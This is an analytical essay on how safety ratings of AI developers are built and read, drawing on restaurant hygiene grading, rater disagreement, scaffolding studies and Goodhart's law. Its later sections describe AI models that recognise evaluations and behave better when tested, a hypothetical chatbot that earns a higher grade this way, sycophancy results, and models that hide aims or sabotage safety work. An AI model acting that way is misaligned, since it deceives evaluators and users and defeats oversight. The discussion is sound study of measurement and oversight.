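*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models a rater whose only aim is to give buyers the best possible estimate of each firm's quality. Firms know their own quality, and the rater measures it perfectly. Applying for a rating takes every firm the same time and trouble, so a firm applies only if the rating would raise buyers' estimate of its quality by enough to justify the effort.

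Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applying for a rating costs a firm as much as a 40-point drop in buyers' estimate of its quality. If the rater publishes exact scores, only firms at 80 or above apply. Buyers assume that each unrated firm has the average quality of the unrated group, which is 40. A firm with a quality of 60 does better unrated, because its score would be worth only 20 after the cost of applying.

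Now suppose the rater announces only whether a firm scores above 50. The firm at 60 passes, as do firms at 99, and buyers treat every passing firm as a 75. After the cost of the rating, the firm is left with 35, more than the 25 it would get by staying unrated. Half of all firms now apply, up from a fifth.

The table also includes a mixed scheme, which reports only a pass for firms between 40 and 80 and the exact score for those above 80. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between a firm's quality and buyers' estimate of it.

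| What the rater publishes | Firms that apply | Typical error if firms must apply | Typical error if the rater scores every firm anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 80 and above | 20.7 points | 0 |
| Pass or fail at 50 | 50 and above | 14.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Pass from 40, exact scores from 80 | 40 and above | 10.3 points | 10.3 points |

Without any ratings, the typical error would be 28.9 points. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact scores for everyone are never the best choice when applying has a cost, no matter how quality is spread among firms. But the size of the cost matters a lot. If applying costs only 10 points, exact scores leave an error of 2.6 points and easily beat pass or fail.

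The argument fails when a rater doesn't need the firm's consent, as the last column shows. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI rate companies whether or not they apply, so publishing only a coarse grade loses information without attracting more participants. Harbaugh and Rasmusen limit their argument to voluntary certification, and they found the pattern it predicts in environmental labels. Only five of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades.

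The theory fits the Foundation Model Transparency Index better, because companies choose whether to write a report for it. The model predicts that a middling firm will withdraw when scores are exact, as Microsoft did after a near-average score. A simple pass mark might have kept Microsoft in the index, although companies gave other reasons for declining to take part.

The model also assumes that buyers treat a missing grade as a bad sign, but they can be wrong to do so. Maricopa County in Arizona lets restaurants choose whether to receive a hygiene grade. According to *Incomplete Disclosure*, the better A restaurants there tended not to disclose their grades, probably because they felt no need to prove themselves, while the weaker As and better Bs disclosed theirs.

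The other argument for coarse grades is that they are easier to use. Restaurants are the best place to test this, because cities have graded their hygiene for decades and economists have data on customers, inspections and illness.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast three evenings of hidden-camera footage from dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their inspection grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Cities within the county could choose whether to adopt it, and most did within a year.

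Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection results, restaurant revenue from tax records and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue was unrelated to hygiene scores before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

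The fall in illness was the most important finding because the higher scores alone could have come from either cleaner kitchens or inspectors who became more generous once a grade was at stake. Jin and Leslie used the hospital data to rule out the second explanation.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found a better explanation for the fall in illness. They extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data, which ran from 1995 to 1999, to cover 1983 to 2009, and added decades of laboratory reports. The longer record showed that Southern California had just been through the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. Its main source seems to have been one large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Illness was already falling when the cards arrived, and it also fell in neighbouring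 Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then reran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, but the analysis found almost the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles.

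Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stood by the fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but agreed that it was not significant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave good reasons to doubt this. San Diego, for example, is 120 miles from Los Angeles. Inspectors also needed months to visit Los Angeles County's 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread slowly. But the original analysis shows the same effect across all of southern California in the first three months of 1998.

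So the Los Angeles data are not good evidence that grades prevent illness. They are still evidence that customers respond to grades, since Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But without the fall in illness, generous inspectors could again explain the higher scores.

Some evidence also suggests that customers respond more to a simple message than to a number. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A plain alert, shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor conditions, cut those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get another.

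### What an A meant in New York and San Diego

New York began grading restaurants in July 2010. Inspectors add points for violations, so a lower score is better. A restaurant with fewer than 14 points gets an A, one with 14 to 27 a B, and one with 28 or more a C. A restaurant that misses an A on its first inspection is inspected again about a month later, and the second score alone determines its grade.

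*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) counts the restaurant inspections that ended just on either side of the cut-off for an A, which was 13 points or fewer. Before grading, 1,424 ended at 13 points and 1,784 at 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended at 13 and only 1,416 at 14. Some restaurants may have cleaned up just enough to get an A, but inspectors also had a lot of discretion. A leaking pipe, for example, could add anywhere from 2 to 28 points. *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* (Makofske, 2020) argues that posting letters creates a stronger incentive to adjust scores near a cut-off than posting the scores themselves would.

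The bigger problem in New York was that the scores carried little information about the restaurant. A restaurant's score at one first-round inspection explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the next. A restaurant that scored in the A range had a 37% chance of an A-range score the next time, while one that scored in the C range had a 20% chance. Per Se, which has three Michelin stars, got 23 points, then 8 points and an A, and then 41 points at the start of the next round.

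San Diego's scores, unlike New York's, were fairly consistent, but its grades barely distinguished one restaurant from another. One inspection explained about a quarter of the variation in the next. Restaurants that scored 95 or more out of 100 had an 80% chance of doing so again, compared with 47% for those that scored below 95. An A started at 90, and 703 restaurants scored exactly 90 while two scored 89. Of the 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. San Diego's customers would have learned more from the scores than from the letters, while New York's would have learned little from either because its measurements were too noisy.

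*Fudging the Nudge* also found no drop in food poisoning complaints to New York's information line after grading began, or in online searches for "food poisoning" compared with nearby areas. Grading may even have done some harm, because repeat visits to settle grades took up time that inspectors could have spent on more dangerous kitchens.

A coarse grade helps readers only if the measurement behind it is consistent and the cut-offs separate good performers from bad ones. Organizations that rate AI developers have published little data on how consistent their grades are. They could best test this by giving the same evidence to two separate panels and comparing the grades, much as Ho compared successive restaurant inspections.

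### Labels and certificates for AI systems

Researchers have begun to test whether labels affect people's trust in AI systems. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, an early experiment, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label certifying that auditors had found an AI system trustworthy. The label increased people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. It could ease worries about privacy, but less so about how well the system worked.

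Later experiments found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust unless they trusted the institution issuing them. If the same is true of ratings, the AI Safety Index would mostly influence people who already trust the Future of Life Institute. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses one explanation for the mixed results, that a label helps most when a system seems moderately trustworthy and does little when people already trust or distrust it.

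A label can also change people's impressions of qualities it doesn't describe. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines that described AI in cars with one of those two words. Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" didn't change their judgements of particular driving scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

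Increasing trust is useful only if people trust better systems more. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing part of an inheritance through their bank. One group had an automated adviser with no quality label, another had one with a certificate, a third had one with a mathematical proof that it took account of the investor's preferences, and a fourth had a certified human adviser. The proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate because it covers every possible input rather than a sample of tests. Yet the type of assurance made almost no difference to people's trust.

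Participants' trust changed a lot when the researchers then told them whether their investment had succeeded or failed. The result of a single investment is some of the weakest evidence of an adviser's quality because it depends partly on luck, yet participants responded to it after largely ignoring the best evidence.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested true and important labels on a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Participants talked to the chatbot while a banner stayed above the conversation. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no measurable effect. Banners that warned of its sycophancy reduced trust slightly. A person with average trust after a warning would still trust the chatbot more than about 43 to 46 out of 100 people who had seen no banner. The warnings had little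 effect on how far people followed its advice.

These experiments tested seals, descriptions and warnings for particular AI systems, not letter grades for companies, so they are only indirect evidence about developer ratings. They do suggest that an accurate grade may not change what people do. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, note that people may misread ratings when they rarely get clear feedback on quality. Drivers at least hear about crashes, but chatbot users can't see whether the developer would keep a dangerous model secure.

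### Who can use a developer's grade

Someone who buys a five-star car instead of a three-star one mostly reduces their own risk. Switching chatbots doesn't protect the user in this way from the most severe risks. If a model from a company with an F helped someone make a biological weapon, people who had cancelled their subscriptions or never used a chatbot would be in as much danger as current subscribers. A grade can reduce this kind of risk only by changing what companies do or what governments require, and one person's purchase has almost no influence on either.

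A customer choosing between chatbots needs a ranking, but a voter or lawmaker needs to know whether even the best company is careful enough. For voters and lawmakers, it matters more that no company got above a C+ in the AI Safety Index than which company came first.

Business customers are in between, because a supplier's failures can harm them directly. eWeek, a trade publication, calls the Index more useful as a benchmark of suppliers' governance than as a ranking of products. It advises companies buying AI to ask suppliers for current test results, plans for handling incidents and the reasons for any major change in their safety commitments. It also warns that a strong governance score doesn't show how well a model will resist attacks in a particular company's systems. This advice isn't evidence of what buyers do. The transparency index provides better evidence, because some developers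 took part in it after their business customers had asked about openness, and for that reason.

Journalists at Axios, AFP and Semafor have reported on ratings of AI developers, and a C+ fits in a headline more easily than 37 indicators. This coverage could affect a company's reputation even if few readers change chatbots. It could also reach employees and investors, who have more influence than a single customer. An engineer with several job offers can turn down a company with an F, and a large investor can ask its managers to explain the grade. Both can often find out more than the grade shows, so it may be most useful to them as a reason to ask questions.

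Restaurant grades show how widely a simple result can be cited in politics. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading after Jin and Leslie's study came out. Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators had cited the study's reported fall in illness in 61% of the debates over these laws. Nobody re-examined the study's finding for 16 years. Lawmakers who quote the AI Safety Index could run into a similar problem, because the headline that no company did better than a C+ depends on the Institute's practice of rounding down.

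## What a single grade leaves out

The Future of Life Institute averages six domain grades to get a company's overall grade in the AI Safety Index. Combining those grades in another way would have given readers a different impression of the companies.

### Two other ways to combine the grades

The table applies two other rules to the Summer 2026 edition. One drops the information-sharing domain, for readers who care more about what companies do than how much they publish. The other, a weakest-link rule, gives each company its lowest domain grade.

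| Company | Published score | Without information sharing | Weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.45–2.53 (C+) | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.14–2.20 (C) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 1.81–1.87 (C-) | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.24–1.32 (D or D+) | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 0.80–0.86 (D-) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.78–0.84 (D-) | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0.52–0.58 (F) | F |
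| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.36–0.42 (F) | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0.20–0.26 (F) | F |

The middle column gives ranges because the Institute doesn't publish domain scores. Anthropic's six scores average 2.66, so they add up to about 15.96. Its B+ for information sharing represents a score from 3.3 to just under 3.7. That leaves between 12.26 and 12.66 for the other five domains, an average of 2.45 to 2.53.

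Dropping the information sharing domain lowers scores by 0.2 at most. The order stays the same, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and only Google DeepMind is certain to get a lower letter grade, because it was just above a cut-off. Openness still counts in other domains. Risk assessment has an indicator for how openly a company explains its methods of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, and governance has one for publishing the whistleblowing policy.

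Grading each company by its weakest domain changes the results much more. No company gets above a D+, six of the nine fail, and Anthropic and OpenAI tie. The D+ is probably more useful than the C+ to a voter who wants to know whether any developer is ready for the systems it is trying to build. But this method doesn't help an engineer choose between job offers from Meta and Mistral, because both companies get an F even though Meta failed one domain and Mistral failed five.

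Under the weakest-link rule, the overall grade is the grade for existential safety, because that grade is the lowest or tied for lowest for all nine companies. If the Institute had left out that domain, the weakest-link grades would have been C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, D- for Meta and F for the rest. Anthropic's average over the other five domains would have been a B-, so its grades under the two rules would have been one step apart instead of three. A rater's choice of domains matters more under a weakest-link rule than under averaging, where each domain counts for only a sixth.

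Common Sense Media has a stronger case for refusing to average than the Index would, because it bases its lowest ratings on failures its testers saw. An F for existential safety in the Index is a judgement about a company's plans for systems that don't exist yet. That may be the most important judgement in the Index, but it is also the hardest to check.

### When raters disagree

A reader who sees only one rating can't tell whether another rater would agree with it. The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch (2025) have all rated Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table gives each company's score, with its rank among the five in brackets.

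| Company | AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, March 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 34% (1) | 27% (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) | 33% (2) | 17% (3) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) | 20% (4) | 21% (2) |
| Meta | 1.10 (5) | 1.32 (4) | 21% (3) | 5% (4) |
| xAI | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 16% (5) | 3% (5) |

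A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. If the total is D and there are n companies, the correlation is:

1 − 6D / (n × (n² − 1))

For five companies, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, Google DeepMind and xAI are each one place away from their SaferAI rank, and Meta is two places away. D is therefore 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and the correlation is 0.7. In the Summer 2026 edition, only Google DeepMind and Meta differ from their SaferAI rank, by one place each, so D is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. AI Lab Watch has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI and 0.9 with the Summer edition.

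Five companies are too few for these high correlations to prove much. A random ranking would have a correlation of 0.7 or more with SaferAI's about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders), and 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. Small changes in score can also change the correlations a lot. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, and if they swapped places, the correlation with the Summer edition would be a perfect 1.

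Some of the agreement also arises because the Institute reuses material from both of the other raters. The correlation rose from 0.7 to 0.9 because xAI fell and Meta improved in the Index, and both figures use the same SaferAI scores. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the raters' methods have become more alike.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between developers' scores. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score, while SaferAI rates them almost equal.

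### Why Meta and Google DeepMind swap places

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to SaferAI's focus on safety frameworks. Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models could lead to a catastrophe and how the company will monitor them after release. Google DeepMind's framework has more wording that leaves the company free to decide later, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

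AI Lab Watch also gives credit for work a company has already done. Google DeepMind scores 29% for testing its models for dangerous abilities and 56% for supporting safety research, while Meta scores 1% and 28%. Under AI Lab Watch's weights, these two categories, which SaferAI doesn't count, account for about 11 points of the 16-point gap between the companies.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other". That fairly describes SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement with the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers assessed much the same subject as SaferAI and judged it differently. In the Index's safety frameworks domain, where the panel uses SaferAI's criteria, Google DeepMind still scores higher, with a C to Meta's C-. In the Winter edition the gap was wider, a C+ to a D+. The Summer reviewers praised Google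 DeepMind for basing its security levels on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and marked Meta down for its treatment of chemical and biological risks.

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance conduct, which investors use, have the same problem. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six such raters and found that the correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They sorted the raters' indicators into common categories so that they could divide the disagreement into three parts:

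| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters judge the same subject with different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | Raters include different subjects | 38% |
| Weights | Raters differ on how much each subject matters | 6% |

Berg and colleagues also found that a rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. An expert panel could have the same bias, since its members know which company they are grading and may already have an opinion of it.

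The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind involves both what the raters assess and how they measure it. Weights matter less, at least for AI Lab Watch. It gives risk assessment 27% of the total and planning only 6%, but if all seven categories counted equally, no company's score would change by more than two points, and the only change in the order of the five would be a tie between Meta and xAI. At SaferAI, however, Anthropic's one-point lead depends on how much governance counts. There are too few companies to divide the AI raters' disagreement into reliable percentages, as Berg and colleagues did in their study.

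What a reader can do about a disagreement between raters depends on its source. If the raters differ in scope, the reader can choose the one that covers the subject they care about, but if they differ in measurement, the reader has to look at the evidence or accept that experts disagree.

### How sure the rater is

Raters also leave out how certain they are. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

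As a rough calculation, suppose that five reviewers graded each domain and that their grades typically differed from the average by 0.7, or about two steps, such as from a C to a B-. If those differences were independent, chance alone would give each company's overall score a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, and the gap between two companies a margin of about 0.35. Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI would be just outside that margin, and OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind would be inside it.

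The true margins could be larger or smaller. A strict reviewer lowers every company's score, which affects the letter grades more than the gaps between companies. The Institute could settle the question without naming the reviewers by publishing the highest and lowest grade each company received in each domain.

Disagreement among reviewers is only part of the uncertainty, because all of them may lack the same facts. Outsiders know very little about how well companies protect their models from theft, and the three raters deal with this in three ways:

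- The Institute can't assess what companies spend on it. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. That is a different subject, since a company could study how well its model helps hackers and still let hackers steal it.
- AI Lab Watch scores companies on preparing to keep out the world's most capable hackers. No company gets more than 5%, and the category counts for 12% of the total.
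- SaferAI scores what companies have written about security. Amazon gets 74%.

A blank score, a 5% or a 74% can therefore depend more on how much the rater knows, or how high its standard is, than on how safe the models are.

Outsiders know even less about how companies use new models internally before release. This gap is serious because a model can cause harm at that stage, for example by interfering with the company's safety work. Only three of the 35 questions in the Institute's company survey were about internal use. AI Lab Watch assigns 21% of its total score to preventing harm from models that hide their aims and undermine safety measures, especially during internal use, and no company scores more than 8% in that category.

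The Institute also says its current harms domain probably understates real harm. It lists psychosis linked to AI use, people's declining ability to think for themselves, effects on schools, concentration of power and environmental costs as harms that are hard to measure or trace to one company. The grade covers what the Institute could compare, and readers can't tell from the letter how much that leaves out.

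*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a way to report confidence separately. Outside auditors with secure access to confidential information would check developers' claims, and four "AI Assurance Levels" would show how thorough the check was. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

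An assurance level describes how well established an audit's findings are, not how safe the developer is, so an audit at any level could find good or terrible practices. If a rater published a B from a brief audit and a C from continuous checking, readers would know that the C was better established. None of the three ratings compared here would count as an audit under this definition, because the raters rely mostly on public information.

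The proposal has drawbacks. Auditors need a company's cooperation unless the law requires it, so companies with something to hide could refuse, as several companies did when asked to submit reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Two results are also harder to fit in a headline than one. Some readers would ignore the assurance level, but regulators, insurers and business customers would be more likely to use it.

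On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman writes that he endorses "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights are largely judgement calls. When a reader asked why he published so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them, he replied that they were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute. He is probably right that a rough score is better than none, but adding a range would be better still, because readers look at the scores first and would see his doubts there.

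### One model, several safety scores

Another problem with ratings based on tests is that an AI model's score can change with the software around it. A company might use a model to answer questions directly, or put it inside a system that splits up tasks, calls tools or uses a second copy of the model to check the answers.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from different developers in four set-ups. In the first, the model answered questions directly. In the second, it could use simple tools, such as a calculator, and in the third, a critic reviewed each answer. The fourth, called map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, had the model answer them separately and combined the results. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusing the right requests, and Gringras analysed 60,112 answers.

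On average, the tools and the critic made almost no difference, but map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The averages hid large differences between models. The table shows how often models resisted pressure to agree in the sycophancy test.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
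| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

When the set-up changed, Claude fell from first place to third and Llama's score nearly tripled. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that the set-up didn't matter.

Some of these changes may come from the test rather than the model. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split them into smaller questions. The form of the question mattered even without map-reduce. On matched sycophancy questions, the models resisted pressure 33.7% of the time when they chose from a list and 53.3% when they answered in their own words. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice version and Claude on the open-ended one. Gringras scored one version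 with an automatic match and the other with an AI judge, so the gap may partly reflect the scoring.

The study has other limits. Gringras built much of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points without Claude. The set-ups were simpler than the ones companies sell, and none of the tests covered catastrophic risks such as help with weapons.

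The results still matter for the AI Safety Index because its current harms domain relies partly on benchmark scores for models tested on their own. One of those benchmarks, HELM Safety, includes the bias test that Gringras used. On the ambiguous questions in that test, DeepSeek's model chose a biased answer 2.7% of the time when asked directly and 28.9% of the time under map-reduce.

Gringras also estimated how reliable one overall safety score would be. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the choice of tests and set-ups has no effect on how models' scores compare, the estimate was 0.25. The calculation included only five models, so the plausible range ran from 0 to 0.88. The study therefore found no good evidence for relying on an overall score, but it can't show that such a score is worthless. Gringras projected that using 12 tests and eight set-ups instead of four of each would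 raise the estimate to 0.51.

Gringras proposes a "Scaffold Safety Scorecard", a table with a row for each kind of safety, a column for each set-up, and deliberately no overall score. For each set-up, it also gives how many questions it would take to get one more unsafe answer than from asking the model directly. It records how carefully the tester worked, for example whether they fixed their plan in advance.

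A business adding a model to its own software would find this table much more useful than a letter grade, because it could read the column closest to its own system. A parent or voter probably wouldn't read the table. Raters could serve both groups by publishing the table and basing the headline result on the worst column, although that result would depend on which set-ups they included.

### Careful companies and dangerous models

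A good grade for a company's practices is not evidence that its models are harmless. Anthropic had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's Index, and its models were among the most dangerous in the wrong hands. The Index's Summer edition describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds.

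These facts don't contradict each other, since a company with more dangerous models has more reason to be careful. But the indicators give little weight to the danger itself. The indicator for dangerous abilities concerns whether the company tests for them, so a developer could do well on it even if its tests showed that the model could help build a weapon. If Anthropic's next model were twice as good at finding security flaws and the company's practices stayed the same, Anthropic's grade might not change, even though those practices would have to prevent much more harm.

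Reviewers may consider how much damage a company's models could do when they judge how well it controls serious harm, which is part of the Institute's grading scale, but readers can't tell whether they did. Mistral's F comes from weak benchmark results, missing documents and a lack of engagement with extreme risks. It doesn't show that Mistral's models could do as much damage as Anthropic's.

The Institute describes the Index as an assessment of "how responsibly" companies develop and deploy AI, and eWeek cautions that its scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. Both descriptions are accurate, but a letter grade alone doesn't convey them. A rater could separately report how dangerous a company's strongest released model would be without its safeguards, based on the developer's own tests and any outside ones. Most readers would worry more about a C+ if it appeared beside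 "very dangerous without safeguards", and probably less about an F if it appeared beside "limited danger".

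## How a company can raise its grade without becoming safer

Because raters can't measure safety directly, they measure things that usually go with it, such as a detailed safety framework or a low rate of harmful answers. A company can sometimes improve these without reducing any danger.

In 1975, while writing about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to control the economy with it. People now usually take Goodhart's law to mean, more broadly, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics, and added that the pressure to meet a target can damage the work being measured. If a city judges its police by the share of crimes they solve, officers may stop recording the crimes that look hard to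 solve.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why this happens even when nobody cheats. An employee with several tasks will shift effort towards the ones that earn a reward, and an employer can reward only what it can measure.

Suppose a developer has eight safety staff. Four run tests that a rater looks at, and four protect the model from theft, which the rater can't see. If the benefit of each job is the square root of the number of people doing it, each extra person adds less than the one before, and the total benefit is 2 + 2 = 4. If the company moves three people from security to testing, its rating improves because the benefit from testing rises from 2 to 2.65, but the company becomes less safe because the total falls to 2.65 + 1 = 3.65.

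A rating can still do good if it makes the company spend more on safety overall. If the company also hired two new testers, the benefit would be 3 + 1 = 4, as at the start, and any further hiring would raise it further. Ratings are therefore most likely to backfire at companies that won't increase their safety budgets.

### Writing for the rater

Documents are usually the easiest thing for a company to improve. SaferAI's peer ceiling is 51%, the score a framework would get if it had every competitor's best provisions, so a company could reach about that score by copying text. SaferAI's suggested improvements would make this even easier.

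No company seems to have tried this on a large scale, since the highest score is 34%. The best example of a company promising more than it does is xAI, whose framework scored 16% even though the company had released Grok 4 without the promised test report. This doesn't prove that xAI wrote the framework to please raters, since it had already agreed at the Seoul summit to publish one. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

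Companies have a harder time raising their AI Safety Index grades without becoming safer because the index's reviewers also look at test results and incidents, though the index gives some credit for signing statements and answering a survey.

### Training for the test

A developer that knows a rater's questions can train its model on them, which may raise the model's score on those questions without improving its answers to similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, checked for this by writing more than a thousand new school maths problems to match a well-known set that had long been public. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both, so making a test public doesn't always make its results unreliable.

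A developer can also tune a special version of its model for a test. In April 2025 Meta publicised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena measures popularity rather than safety, but a company could do the same with a safety test unless the rater insisted on testing the product on sale, as MLCommons does for AILuminate.

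MLCommons also keeps its official prompts secret, but a developer could probably still raise its AILuminate grade by training on the 12,000 practice prompts, which come from the same pool. Some of that improvement would help real users, and some would come only from the model learning the habits of the three suppliers who wrote the prompts. AILuminate passes specialised advice that comes with a disclaimer, so a developer could also raise its grade by adding "see a doctor" to every answer about medicine. No published evidence indicates that any company has done either for AILuminate.

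### Products that detect the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US in 2017.

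Official tests missed the cheating for years because every car went through the same known routine on rollers. The evidence came from a test Volkswagen had not prepared for, in which a West Virginia University team measured exhaust on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit. The two Volkswagens in the study emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit.

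AI models can now detect some tests too. In 2026, developers' system cards and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and that their behaviour can change when they do. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect tests, but a model can learn to do so in training, from the many descriptions of AI tests on the internet or because test questions look different from what users ask.

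Either way, the rater gets a misleading result. The table shows a hypothetical chatbot before and after one update, graded under AILuminate's rules against a reference system that gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to real users | 4% | 4% |
| Harmful answers when the chatbot detects a test | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of test prompts it detects | 50% | 90% |
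| Harmful answers the rater measures | 2.25% | 0.85% |
| Grade it gets | Good | Very Good |
| Grade it should get | Fair | Fair |

The chatbot's grade improves although it treats its users the same as before. Detecting a test could also lower a model's score, if the model answered a dangerous question more freely because the situation looked fictional.

In version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic would not guarantee that it could always make a strong case that its models won't commit sabotage, because the models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

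### Choosing which results the public sees

A company can also raise its apparent grade by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Real versions do differ in quality, so some of the top version's lead would be genuine, but readers can't tell how much.

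The better-documented tactic for safety ratings is to decline to participate, as Microsoft did with the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can also avoid a SaferAI score by never publishing a safety framework, and having no score may look better than Cohere's 8%.

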